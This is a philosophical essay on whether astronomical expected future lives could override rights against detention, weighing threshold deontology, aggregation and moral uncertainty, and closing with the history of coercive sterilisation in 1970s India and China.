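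Alexander raised a separate difficulty, which assumes that saving a hundred people is exactly enough to justify torturing one innocent person. In his example, a terrorist has hidden a hundred hostages with bombs, and the police torture his innocent mother until he reveals where one of them is. Only ninety-nine are now in danger, so the police must stop, having tortured her to save one person. Cook answered that they should continue, because saving all hundred justifies all of the torture. But he accepted that the torture would never have been permissible if the terrorist stopped talking after revealing fifty locations, and the police can't know when they begin whether he will.

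Stopping halfway is less absurd with imprisonment. If the first arrests bring the danger below the threshold, the state should release the people it holds on weak evidence, even though some danger remains.

In another of Alexander's cases there are only ninety-nine hostages. The police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb to reach the threshold of a hundred, then torture the mother and save everyone. The man may even be better off, since he had risked injury where he was. Cook argued that the police wronged him by using him as a means to the torture. That objection covers the lure, but a government can also raise the number of people in danger without tricking anyone. If it leaves dangerous materials unguarded, the number may later reach a threshold that a few locks would have kept it below. A rule could exclude danger that the government had carelessly allowed to grow, but then citizens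 would be less safe because of its neglect.

### When everyone exceeds the threshold

So far the harm to be averted has been the loss of a city. Now suppose that one attacker could end humanity, and count the 10¹⁶ lives of Bostrom's conservative estimate. A person picked at random, with a one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker, then carries an expected loss of ten billion lives:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives

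Even if the threshold T were a million lives for each person jailed, the expected benefit of jailing any person on Earth would exceed it ten thousand times over. A state would still have practical reasons not to jail everyone, since nobody would be left to grow food, but no one's right to liberty would play any part in the decision.

The same thing happens when the danger is remote. In the earlier example, where a policy removes a hundredth of a 1% extinction risk, each person's compliance lowered the risk by an average of one in a trillion. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, that is worth 10,000 lives, or two hundred times Nagel's figure for killing an innocent person. Almost anything a person does might change the odds of extinction by a trillionth, so if expected future lives count towards T, constraints hardly ever apply. Raising T would not solve the problem, because with Bostrom's larger estimate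 of 10⁵² lives, the expected gain would exceed any threshold low enough to let a state save a city.

Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism does not support mass detention. They argued that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, but only when "there are no serious side-constraints", as *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* quotes them. That essay defends their principle as extremely modest, since moderate deontology already allows even the most serious constraints to be overridden. But if expected future lives can override them, the exception for side-constraints protects nobody. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejected the broader "Stakes Principle", on which high enough stakes make constraints insignificant, though he granted that the value of the far future may be astronomical.

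### Five ways to keep the constraint

Walzer's insistence on imminent danger suggests counting only harms that are close or nearly certain. This excludes the one-in-a-trillion cases, but its answer about Bostrom's prisoners depends on how they are grouped. Each has a 1% chance of being a plotter. If their chances are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one plotter among a hundred such people, and over 99.99% among a thousand. An official could therefore make the danger count as "nearly certain" by considering suspects in large groups, or dismiss a pandemic risk by considering one pathogen at a time. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) argues that rules for ignoring improbable outcomes can't avoid this problem.

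A believer in rights has good reason to insist on considering suspects one at a time, because each prisoner has a right of their own and deserves a separate justification. That would rule out locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. It might also rule out a two-week quarantine for someone with a 5% chance of carrying a deadly virus, unless shorter restrictions required a lower probability.

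Counting only present people caps the stakes at eight billion lives. One person's compliance is then worth less than a hundredth of a life, far below any plausible T, while a threat to a whole city still counts in full. Defenders of this cap must explain why future people should be left out, which depends on whether people who may never exist have claims at all. A compromise would let a government consider future lives when choosing among policies that respect rights, but not when deciding whether the stakes are high enough to violate them.

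Brennan's conditions may also rule out the astronomical sum. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a century-long life is worth about three thousandths of a second to the person who gets it, surely below any minimum. Even the whole policy, which lowers the risk by one in 10,000, gives each person the equivalent of less than four days, so nobody gains as much as a detainee loses in a year. A defender of detention would answer that each victim of extinction loses a whole life, whatever the odds were beforehand. Cook thought the conditions had odd results. Under them, saving a million thumbs could not justify taking one person's arm, but if doing so also saved someone else's arm, all million thumbs might count.

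A threshold could also rise with the stakes themselves. If T is a fraction τ of the N lives at risk, and Δp is the fall in the risk, the rule becomes

N × Δp > τ × N, which is the same as Δp > τ

The number of lives cancels out, so a threshold that rises without limit becomes a minimum change in probability. With τ at 1%, a measure that lowered the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99% could not justify any violation, however large the future. On its own, this rule would let a state jail an innocent person to save one life for certain, so it must be combined with an ordinary T. It also has the drawbacks that Tarsney identified in any rule that disregards small changes in probability.

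Some philosophers would rather return to absolutism, on which no consequences justify violating a right. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Few people can accept that when the world might actually perish, and absolutism still faces difficult questions about probability. Every criminal court convicts some innocent people. An absolutist can say that a fair court aims to jail only the guilty, but an official applying the 1% rule could say the same, and would release any innocent people he could identify. To condemn the official but not the court, the absolutist has to say how strong the evidence must be, which again raises Ellis's question about where to draw the line.

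Absolutism may work better as a rule for institutions. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that law which permits torture becomes corrupt in its essence. *Heaven*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, points out that this leaves open whether an official might ever be right to break the law. A state could similarly ban all detention on weak evidence and leave any official who ignored the ban to answer for it in court.

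### Hostages, suspects and taxpayers

The terrorist's mother and the hundred innocent prisoners have different complaints. The police use the mother because her suffering makes the terrorist talk. The innocent prisoners serve no such purpose, since the city would be just as safe if they all escaped and the plotters stayed in prison. The constraint against using people as a means, which many deontologists consider the strictest, therefore doesn't cover them unless the state jails them to frighten others or to put pressure on a relative.

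The innocent detainees can complain that the state seriously harms them on evidence that is probably wrong about them. One way to strengthen this complaint is to require that a person be liable to the harm, meaning that they have lost their right against it through their own conduct. Someone who has started to assemble a bomb is liable to arrest, but someone who merely resembles plotters in a database is not.

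Being a threat is different from being liable. Crooked Timber's *Occam’s Phaser?* (2012) discusses Nozick's example of an innocent man thrown down a well towards you, who will crush you unless you destroy him with a ray gun. Nozick asked whether you may fire. Burri argued that you have a reason of justice to treat your interests as equal to his, so neither of you has priority. The hundred prisoners have a stronger claim than the falling man because none of them is about to hurt anyone.

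A strict rule that the state may confine only people who have made themselves liable through misconduct would forbid jailing the hundred innocent people, whatever the stakes. It would also forbid quarantine, because catching a virus is not misconduct. It seems more reasonable to require liability for long imprisonment but allow shorter restrictions on people who may be dangerous, especially if the state compensates them. Nozick allowed some violations of a person's boundaries on condition of full compensation, though elsewhere he worried that this still used people as means. A government can pay for two weeks of lost wages and provide a comfortable room, but no payment would make up for 40 years in prison, so even this more permissive part of his theory would not allow the hundred-to-one policy.

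Nozick thought that seizing the fruits of people's labour took their time without their consent, but most threshold deontologists would set a much lower T for a tax than for a prison sentence. Even a modest reduction in risk could justify a tax, counting only people alive now. The option of taxation also makes prison harder to justify, because H should include only the harm that jailing people would avert beyond what the state could avert by spending money. If paying for guards, detectors and better investigations would stop nine plotters in ten, only stopping the tenth can count in favour of locking up innocent people.

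## Whether the claims of people who may never exist add up

Almost any threshold for overriding rights is met if 10¹⁶ future lives count towards it. Some philosophers would exclude most of those lives, because they doubt that tiny benefits to enormous numbers of people can outweigh one person's serious loss. Others doubt that people who may never exist have claims on anyone now. Nearly all of them were writing about how to spend money, so applying their answers to detention requires further argument.

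### From the best future to a duty

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defended two claims, one about value and one about duty. The first is that, in the most important decisions people face today, the near-best options are those near-best for the far future. The second is that people ought to choose one of those options. The second claim doesn't follow from the first alone, because people don't always have to do what is best.

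To connect them, Greaves and MacAskill used what philosophers call the stakes-sensitivity principle. It tells people to choose a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, but only if "there are no serious side-constraints" and any personal prerogatives in the way are fairly small. (A personal prerogative is a permission to give extra weight to one's own life and family.)

Because of the first condition, anyone who wants to justify detaining innocent people needs another premise. Greaves and MacAskill were thinking of choices that violate nobody's rights, such as which charity to fund or which career to follow.

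In a footnote they asked whether their view would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had made the world more liberal in the long run. They thought not, since they found something close to absolutism much more plausible for constraints as serious as the one against killing. They also thought that some other option would almost always do a similar amount of long-term good without violating the constraint, as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. That prediction about people's options is probably right for most revolutions, but it would not help in the easy nukes scenario if jailing suspects were the only way to save cities.

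The 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* was broader than the current one. It claimed that when the stakes are very high, constraints and prerogatives "tend to be outweighed", and one ought to do whatever is best. It made no exception for serious constraints, so a minister could have cited it to defend a detention camp. Critics who accuse longtermists of licensing atrocities have a better case against that wording than against the current one.

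The current principle still leaves room for milder coercion, because it excludes only *serious* constraints. On most views, a ban on selling DNA synthesis machines restricts people without violating a serious constraint. Greaves and MacAskill also pointed to wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. But a duty to make a sacrifice doesn't by itself entitle anyone else to enforce it. For example, the police may not force people to visit their lonely relatives, even though people ought to.

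### Jones and the World Cup

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon invented a case that Mogensen used against the 2019 principle. Electrical equipment has pinned Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think they should free him no matter how many people are watching.

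Suppose Jones's hour of pain is as bad as a million viewers each missing the match. With a billion viewers, leaving him there does a thousand times more good than freeing him. If the staff ought to free him anyway, a large amount of value can't by itself settle what people ought to do. Mogensen's argument works even if the staff are only permitted to free him.

One could reply that freeing Jones is the better outcome because missed football never adds up to something as bad as an hour of shocks. Mogensen answered with a series of small steps. A large crowd suffering pain slightly milder than Jones's would be worse than Jones suffering alone. A much larger crowd suffering slightly milder pain than that would be worse still, and so on until the pain has shrunk to annoyance at a lost broadcast. If each step makes things worse, then the annoyance of enough viewers is worse than Jones's agony.

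The same steps seem to show that the staff ought to leave Jones where he is. Mogensen blocked that conclusion by denying that if you ought to do A rather than B, and B rather than C, then you ought to do A rather than C. His example was a runaway train. You ought to divert the train towards one person, whom it will kill, rather than let it kill five. You ought to let it kill the five rather than push someone into its path who would stop it and survive, but with a life barely worth living. But if the person you could push is the same one the diverted train would kill, pushing is better for that person and worse for nobody, so it is false that you ought to divert the train rather than push.

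### A tiny chance for each of a hundred million people

Aggregation means adding up many people's claims so that they can outweigh one person's. In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) distinguished three positions. Full aggregation always allows this, non-aggregation never does, and limited (or partial) aggregation allows it only when the harms are similar enough. Under limited aggregation, the claims of ten people facing severe disability can outweigh the claim of one person facing death, but the claims of people facing headaches cannot, however many there are.

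Heikkinen imagines that Lisa has a million dollars to spend on medical treatment. She can save one patient's life, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over several centuries. Limited aggregation favours saving the patient, even if the foundation would do more good in total. However, longtermists seldom ask anyone to treat minor ailments instead of saving a life. They usually propose giving each future person a tiny chance of avoiding something terrible.

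Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, tested limited aggregation on that kind of offer. A philanthropist called Arthur can pay for an operation for ten patients, who will otherwise die and will almost certainly survive if they have it. Or he can fund AI security research. A country of a hundred million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve it:

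10⁸ people × (10⁻⁶ − 5 × 10⁻⁷) = 50 lives

The research is expected to save 40 more people than the operations. Whether the claims in its favor are also stronger depends on how one describes the people who benefit. An ex ante assessment is based on how much an option improves each particular person's prospects, while an ex post assessment is based on the people who would actually lose out, whoever they turn out to be. In an example from the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, someone can either save Alice for certain or save one of a million other people, chosen by lottery. Ex ante, Alice's claim is a million times stronger than anyone else's. Ex post, one person lives either way, so neither option is better.

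Ex ante, the ten patients have the stronger claims. The operation takes each of them from certain death to almost certain survival, while the research lowers each citizen's risk by one in two million. Curran proposed a "sacrifice test" to decide whether the smaller claims count at all. A small harm is relevant to a large one only if a person may refuse to suffer the small harm even when suffering it would spare someone else the large one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across the road, and crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him. He may not refuse to cross, so tiny risks of death are not relevant to a large risk of death.

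The ex post assessment would be more favourable to the research if each citizen ran a separate risk. About a hundred people would then die without the research and about fifty with it, and Arthur could tell the ten patients that he expected to save fifty others. But a catastrophe kills everyone or no one. Each of the hundred million possible deaths has to be discounted to one in two million, and Arthur would let ten people die while being almost sure that his choice saved nobody.

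Arthur could avoid this result by deciding which claims are relevant before discounting them. One person's claim to avoid death is relevant to another's, so the hundred million claims would then add up and win. Curran replied that this order would forbid a new flight path over an island with a single inhabitant, since any chance of a plane falling on that person would outweigh the convenience of all the passengers.

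Mogensen had already called the ex ante version of this view extremely implausible, because it would put saving one sick patient ahead of vaccinating a population, even if the vaccine would save millions. Curran's ex post version avoids this result for a common disease, since officials can predict that the vaccine will save many people, but not for a pandemic that will probably never come. Curran accepted that limited aggregation may also rule out many current precautions against natural disasters, and suggested that perhaps no consistent theory can both require rescuing people like Jones and let governments prepare for catastrophes.

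Greaves and MacAskill thought such views would rule out too many obligations. Fighting for Britain in the Second World War, voting and cutting one's carbon emissions each give any other particular person only a tiny benefit, yet they argued that people are obliged to act in at least some of these cases. They conceded in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Detention differs from their examples in this respect, because the state knows exactly whom it is locking up.

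Curran's test gives different answers for large and small reductions in risk. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of dying on a 500-mile drive at one in a million. Bostrom's cut of a millionth of a percentage point is therefore worth as much to each living person as avoiding the risk of a five-mile drive. Nobody could decently refuse to drive five miles to spare a stranger a year in prison, so by this test gains that small can't count against the detainee, even if 10¹⁶ people receive them. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99% is worth as much as avoiding the risk of driving 50,000 miles. Someone might reasonably refuse to take that risk to spare a stranger a year in prison. If so, the gains are relevant and add up, and limited aggregation no longer protects the detainee.

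Stricter views protect the detainee more reliably but are harder to accept. The philosopher John Taurek imagined a supply of medicine that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five people who need a fifth each. He denied that saving the five is better, because it is better for them and worse for David, and there is nobody for whom the total is better. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, concluded that the view that numbers never count probably supports a near- to medium-term focus, even though it at first seems to favour the far future as well. People today have only a tiny chance of making a difference to anyone who lives then.

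Contractualists judge an act by whether one could justify it to each person it affects, and they face the same difficulty. Curran argued in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

### People who would never have been born

Parfit's non-identity problem gives a reason to doubt that future people have claims, a point granted in all these arguments. Who gets born depends on which sperm meets which egg, and even a slight change in timing produces a different person. Detaining a hundred million people for a year would change who was conceived that year, and within a few generations it would probably change who everyone was. If life in the year 3000 went better as a result, nobody alive then could say that the detentions had made them better off, because without the detentions they would not exist. If humanity died out instead,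 the people who would have lived in the year 3000 would never exist, and so could have no complaint.

Mogensen argued that this breaks the link between the best future and a duty to bring it about. *Summary*, Southan's short guide to Mogensen's paper, gives a simple version of its main example. Hiroko would be equally content with any choice she makes about having a child. It seems permissible for her to have a mildly happy child rather than none, and to have no child rather than a gloriously happy one. It is then hard to see why it would be wrong to have the mildly happy child when she could have a different, gloriously happy one. Having the happier child would be the better outcome, but having the other one is worse for nobody.

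The stakes in a single birth are low. But Mogensen argued that if Hiroko may make the less good choice once, she may make it again whenever the same situation arises. Over enough repetitions, the total difference in value becomes arbitrarily large, and she still does nothing wrong.

Greaves and MacAskill replied with the example of climate change. Most of its expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any policy against it will change which people are born. If that cancelled our obligations to future people, concern for their welfare would give governments no duty to act, which seems clearly wrong. Mogensen's argument also concerns raising the average welfare of future people, whereas extinction would kill eight billion people whose identities are already fixed.

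For someone worried about coercion, what Mogensen's view permits is more troubling than what it requires. He distinguished a reason's power to require an act from its power to justify one. Saving a stranger at great risk to yourself is not required, but it justifies breaking an important promise. In Southan's account, the welfare of the far future requires nothing of us but can justify a great deal, perhaps even neglecting duties to people alive now. A minister who accepted this could not say that the future required him to detain anyone, but he might still say that it justified doing so. Mogensen's case for weak requirements gives the detainees no protection unless their rights can also withstand justifying reasons.

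The stakes remain astronomical even if happy lives add no value. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, considered the common view that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad, while creating a miserable one is bad. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after a short and painful life, affects one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. At that rate, a future of 10¹⁶ people would include more than 30 billion such children. But these numbers make a poor argument for coercion to prevent extinction, because on this view the miserable lives count against humanity's survival and the happy ones don't count in its favour.

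### Present rights for expected people

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argued that future people have rights now, though weaker ones than ours. In his example, people today spend resources on trivial benefits for themselves instead of on limiting climate change. A later generation solves the problem, so the people who live two thousand years from now suffer no harm. Floris thought the earlier generation had still wronged those future people by ignoring their claims when it made its decision.

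That raises the puzzle of how anyone can wrong a person who doesn't exist. Some philosophers answer that future people will have rights once they are born, and that the violation happens then. Floris objected that this answer can't explain the wrong in his example if a successful rescue means no violation ever happens. He proposed that distant people already have moral status as "expected persons", meaning persons sufficiently likely to exist. He compared them with the dead, whose wishes can bind us although they no longer exist.

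Floris held that actual personhood is more valuable than expected personhood, and that the rights of people alive today are therefore stronger, other things being equal. Some rights of future people can still override some rights of present people. For example, a right not to inherit a ruined climate might outweigh a right to burn coal. Floris considered his theory incompatible with strong longtermism but compatible with making the long-term future one of today's main moral priorities.

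His theory does little to justify detaining people to prevent extinction. A right against bad treatment doesn't include a right to be born, and a person's present standing depends on how likely they are to exist. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, there is an 82% chance that anyone will be alive in two thousand years. At 20% per century, the chance is about 1%. A government that cites a greater danger therefore has a weaker case for counting people in the distant future as expected persons.

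The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects the duty for a different reason. She treats the duty of beneficence as limited by its nature: people must help others often enough, but they have no general duty to choose whatever helps most, even when doing so would require little sacrifice. On this view, saving resources for the far future is one of many acceptable ways to help.

Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends the stakes-sensitivity principle, thought this far too lax. He imagined someone with a finger on a button that will send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. He thought it would be indecent to refuse to press it because one's own cause is music. If a second button supports the arts and only one of the two will work, some people may think it permissible to choose the arts over one life, but surely not if the first button would stop a genocide. Chappell added that good people want to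 act well, not just do what duty strictly requires.

His argument is the stronger one when helping requires no sacrifice. But in his examples, pressing a button threatens nobody, and he stressed that the principle is compatible even with absolute rights. So one can accept everything he says about the robot lifeguard and still deny that anyone may lock up a bystander to keep the robot running.

### One per cent confidence in the total view

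Even after reading these philosophers, an official may have to act without knowing which moral theory is correct. This problem is called moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, defends one way of dealing with it. The official gives each theory a credence, or degree of belief, and multiplies it by the strength of the reasons that theory gives for or against an act. Adding the results for all the theories gives the act's expected choiceworthiness, and the official picks the act with the highest total.

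Suppose the official has 1% credence in the total view, on which an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, and that on this view a detention plan gains 10⁸ units. The other 99% goes to a theory of rights, on which the plan wrongs people by 10⁶ units:

0.01 × 10⁸ − 0.99 × 10⁶ = 1,000,000 − 990,000 = 10,000

The sum narrowly favours detention, although the official is 99% sure that it is wrong. Both inputs come from earlier examples. Bostrom's cut in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point saves 10⁸ lives, and detaining a hundred million people for a year takes away the equivalent of 10⁶ lives.

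If G is the gain on the total view and W is the wrong on the theory of rights, detention wins whenever the credence in the total view is above W/(W + G). With W fixed at 10⁶, the required credence falls quickly as the stakes rise:

| Gain on the total view | Where it comes from | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ lives, risk cut by 1 in 100 million | 1 in 101 |
| 10¹² | 10¹⁶ lives, risk cut by 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in a million |
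| 10⁴⁸ | 10⁵² lives, risk cut by 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10⁴² |

In the last row, hardly anyone could be confident enough in a theory of rights to refuse. This resembles fanaticism within a single theory, except that credence in a theory replaces the probability of an event. Rounding tiny credences down to zero would solve the problem in the last row and perhaps the middle one, but not for an official whose credence in the total view is 1%.

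In *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017), Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed that as the number of lives grows, maximising expected value across theories of population leads people to choose the options favoured by the total view and its close relatives, even if they have little credence in those theories. A rival such as the average view is outweighed because it counts only welfare per person, so the stakes it assigns don't grow with the number of lives.

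When theories are weighted by credence, the total view can outweigh the average view even if it has only 1% credence. Suppose a short future contains only the eight billion people now alive, each with a welfare of 10, and a long future contains 10¹⁶ people, each with a welfare of 9. (Past people are left out for simplicity.) The average view favours the short future by one unit, and the total view favours the long one by about 9 × 10¹⁶. If the two theories agree about the value of raising everyone now alive by one unit, one unit of average welfare equals eight billion units of total welfare. With 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, the case for the short future comes to about 8 × 10⁹, and the case for the long one to about 9 × 10¹⁴, which is more than 100,000 times as large.

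Greaves and Ord's result is about which outcomes are better. Using it to justify coercion also requires assuming that rights violations can be measured on the same scale as welfare and traded against it at some fixed rate.

### Exchange rates and parliaments

Nobody knows that rate. Measured in units of welfare on the total view, the wrong of the detentions might be 10⁶ or 10⁹, and the official's theory of rights gives no way to tell which. At 10⁹, the detention plan loses by a factor of almost a thousand. If the theory is absolutist, the wrong might have to be counted as infinite. The method that lets a tiny credence in the total view justify the detentions would then let the slightest credence in absolutism forbid them, whatever the stakes. That credence would also forbid criminal trials, since some innocent people will always go to prison.

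One remedy is to give every theory equal influence by rescaling its values so that each theory has the same spread across the available options. With only two options, to detain or not, the gap between them becomes the same size on both theories. Credence then decides, and the theory of rights wins by 99 to 1 however large the stakes. But this discards the total view's claim that some decisions matter far more than others. If the official sets the scales over a lifetime of decisions instead of one, an extremely important decision can again carry more weight than the rest, and large stakes regain some of their influence.

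Bostrom sketched a different approach in 2009, drawing on work with Ord. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to one's credence in that theory. The delegates bargain and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning matched its share of the votes, so that a bare majority doesn't ignore everyone else.

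In the official's parliament, 99 delegates represent rights and one represents the total view. The lone delegate can't win by claiming that 10⁵² lives are at stake, because higher stakes don't bring more votes. But it can trade its support on other matters for funding for vaccine research or better air filters, which the other delegates may not strongly oppose. Astronomical stakes would therefore affect the budget long before they led to anyone's imprisonment. The model doesn't include exact rules for bargaining, and different rules can produce different deals, so an official gets less definite advice from it than from a sum.

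### When doubt restrains an official

Moral uncertainty can also hold back someone who was inclined to coerce. If we count only people now alive, the policy that cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99% saves an expected 800,000 lives. Suppose it requires detaining a hundred million people for a month. If each detention counts as a lost month of life, the total loss is equivalent to about 83,000 lives, and a simple consequentialist would approve the policy for its net gain of about 717,000 lives.

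The official may also give some credence to a theory of rights that multiplies the harm to detainees by 50, the weight that Nagel's figure implies. On that theory, the detentions count as 4.2 million lives lost, and the policy does a net wrong equivalent to about 3.4 million lives lost. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness then means rejecting the policy if the official's credence in the theory of rights is above 18%, so even an official who is 80% sure that only consequences matter should refuse to sign the order.

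If the same official adds 10¹⁶ future lives on the consequentialist side, the policy now gains a trillion lives on that theory. The calculation then favors detention unless the official is more than 99.999% sure of the theory of rights, even though nothing has changed about the detainees or the danger to people now alive.

An official has reason to be suspicious of any decision that depends on multiplying a small credence by an enormous number, particularly when a mistake would harm someone else. The parliamentary model avoids that multiplication while giving minority views some influence. With 80 delegates for consequences and 20 for rights, the majority could probably pass the month of detention. But the rights delegates care far more about this vote than about most others, and could trade their support on other votes for confinement at home, full pay and a fixed date of release.

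## Compulsory population control in the 1970s

The examples so far have been hypothetical, but in the 1970s real officials weighed liberty against the catastrophe they feared from population growth. The world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968 and was adding about 2% a year, a rate that would double the population in 35 years. Many biologists and economists expected mass starvation. India and then China responded by heavily pressuring, and often forcing, millions of people to stop having children.

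### The herdsman's sum

The American biologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument for compulsion in "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in *Science* in December 1968. Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin counted as nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing because all the herdsmen share it.

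Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and each extra animal does 3 units of damage (the numbers are only illustrative):

owner's net gain = 1 − 3/10 = +0.7

group's net gain = 1 − 3 = −2

Hardin wrote that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Each herdsman does better by adding an animal, whatever the others do, but if all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 3.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Population Growth and the Governance of Complex Institutions* points out that Hardin was more concerned with population growth than with pastures. He thought parents in a welfare state pass much of the cost of a large family on to everyone else, which puts them in the position of a herdsman on a shared pasture.

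Hardin didn't think appeals to conscience would help. People who respond to them have fewer children than people who ignore them, and he expected children to resemble their parents in this, through heredity or upbringing. If half the couples in a population have two children each, the other half have four, and all the children copy their parents, the two-child group shrinks to a third of the population after one generation and to about 3% after five.

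Hardin's alternative was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His examples included taxes, parking meters and the law against robbing banks. He argued that people accept compulsory taxes because voluntary ones would favour those without a conscience. He called the freedom to breed intolerable, but did not say what the law on births should be or how to punish people who broke it.

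### Lifeboats and a reluctant forecast

Six years later, Hardin (1974) made a harsher argument in *Lifeboat Ethics*, this time about rich and poor countries. He imagined fifty people in a lifeboat with room for ten more, and a hundred others swimming nearby. Taking everyone aboard would sink the boat, while taking ten would use up the safety margin and require someone to choose the ten. Hardin would have admitted nobody, and he opposed food aid and open immigration on the same grounds. This argument no longer requires the consent of a majority "of the people affected", since the swimmers have no vote.

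The economist Robert Heilbroner expected coercion but didn't want it. His book *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974) predicted that population growth, nuclear weapons and industrial damage to the environment would overwhelm free societies. Kirkus Reviews summarised the book's alternative to collapse as austerity enforced by an authoritarian government. The Harvard Crimson's *What Is to Be Done* quoted his view that survival might come to depend on "hierarchies of power" that people welcomed.

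Answering readers in The New York Review of Books that April, Heilbroner described China as "precisely the form of government that can stop the population flood". He insisted that this meant a loss of political and intellectual freedom. The loss would be very great for a Western intellectual like himself, he wrote, but much smaller for people who had never known such freedoms. This estimate was convenient for his argument, but other people would bear the loss, and they weren't free to dispute it. Heilbroner also said that nothing would please him more than to write a recantation in 2000.

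One of those readers, Robert Olson of the University of Illinois, thought Heilbroner had chosen the wrong kind of government for the job. He argued that planning for an uncertain future requires trying things and correcting mistakes, and that a regime whose leader's ideas are treated as infallible is bad at both. Olson noted that the ecology movement and the research on limits to growth had come from places with a good deal of intellectual freedom.

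The political scientist William Ophuls made a forecast much like Heilbroner's. In the Mother Earth News interview *William Ophuls*, he said that scarcity would make societies "more authoritarian and less libertarian", though he called the dangers of this enormous. Both men helped to found eco-authoritarianism, the view that restricting democracy and personal freedom is the only way, or the best way, to avert environmental catastrophe. Later writers have applied this view to climate change.

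### India's eight million operations

India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, proclaimed a state of emergency in June 1975, jailed opposition leaders and censored the press. In April 1976 her health minister, Karan Singh, announced a new population policy. He argued that population growth was holding back the development that might have lowered the birth rate. *Getting family planning and population back on track* quotes his conclusion that the country needed a "direct assault upon this problem".

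The aim was to cut the birth rate from 35 per thousand people to 25 by the mid-1980s. NPTEL's *National Population Policy*, an Indian university course, reprints Singh's statement. He ruled out a national law on compulsory sterilisation "at least for the time being", because much of the country lacked the clinics and administrators to carry it out. He left the states free to pass their own sterilisation laws.

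Maharashtra's legislature passed a bill to sterilise couples with three or more children, but the central government sent it back for revision. Most of the coercion, though, worked through ordinary administration. *The Legacy of Authoritarianism in a Democracy* (Sur, 2022) describes quotas for how many people government employees had to bring in for sterilisation. Some citizens had to show a sterilisation certificate to get housing, irrigation, subsidised food or public health care. Al Jazeera's *India forcibly sterilised 8m men* reports that officials who missed their quotas could lose their pay or their jobs.

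The next government set up a commission under J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice, to investigate the Emergency. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) gives the commission's figures, of which these are a selection:

| | Sterilisations, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Sterilisations, 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 |
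| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |

Local officials carried out nearly twice as many sterilisations as the national target required. The commission also received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations, about one for every 6,000 people sterilised over the two years, and 548 complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people.

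Sur cites a survey in which 72% of those sterilised said they had gone because of government officials, only 19% said they had gone on their own initiative, and none mentioned the cash payment as a reason.

Gandhi unexpectedly called an election in January 1977 and lost it in March. Sterilisations fell below a million the following year. Voters had other reasons to reject her, including the arrests and the censorship. But Sur found that her Congress party also lost more support afterwards in states with more excess sterilisations, and that people in those states still have less confidence in politicians. He estimates that the Emergency as a whole reduced the party's vote share by about four percentage points in later elections.

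### China's projections

In 1979 China's leaders began urging couples to have only one child, and in September 1980 the Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to set an example. Officials enforced the policy with fines, dismissals, compulsory contraception and, in many places, forced abortions and sterilisations. In 1983, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people. From the mid-1980s many rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl, and the one-child limit ended at the start of 2016.

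Population projections played a documented part in China's one-child policy. In its 1980 open letter, the Communist Party warned that at 2.2 children per couple, the population would reach 1.3 billion in twenty years and pass 1.5 billion in forty. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced the most influential calculations to Song Jian, a missile scientist who studied population using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. Song calculated that at three children per woman, China would have more than four billion people by 2080.

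Greenhalgh also found that Song learned the approach from European researchers, whose work drew on *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that warned of worldwide collapse. This is the closest thing to a direct influence of Western catastrophe writing on a coercive policy. But Song's figures became public in early 1980, after the one-child campaign had begun, so they may have done more to harden the policy than to inspire it.

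### Who persuaded whom

There is no good evidence that Hardin or Heilbroner caused either programme. India's government had promoted birth control since 1952, sixteen years before Hardin's essay. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* notes that Indian officials were already using coercion before the Emergency, and that the effort to limit the size of Indian families began as an international project. Al Jazeera reported that the United States made food aid to India conditional on progress with population control, and that the World Bank lent $66 million for sterilisation.

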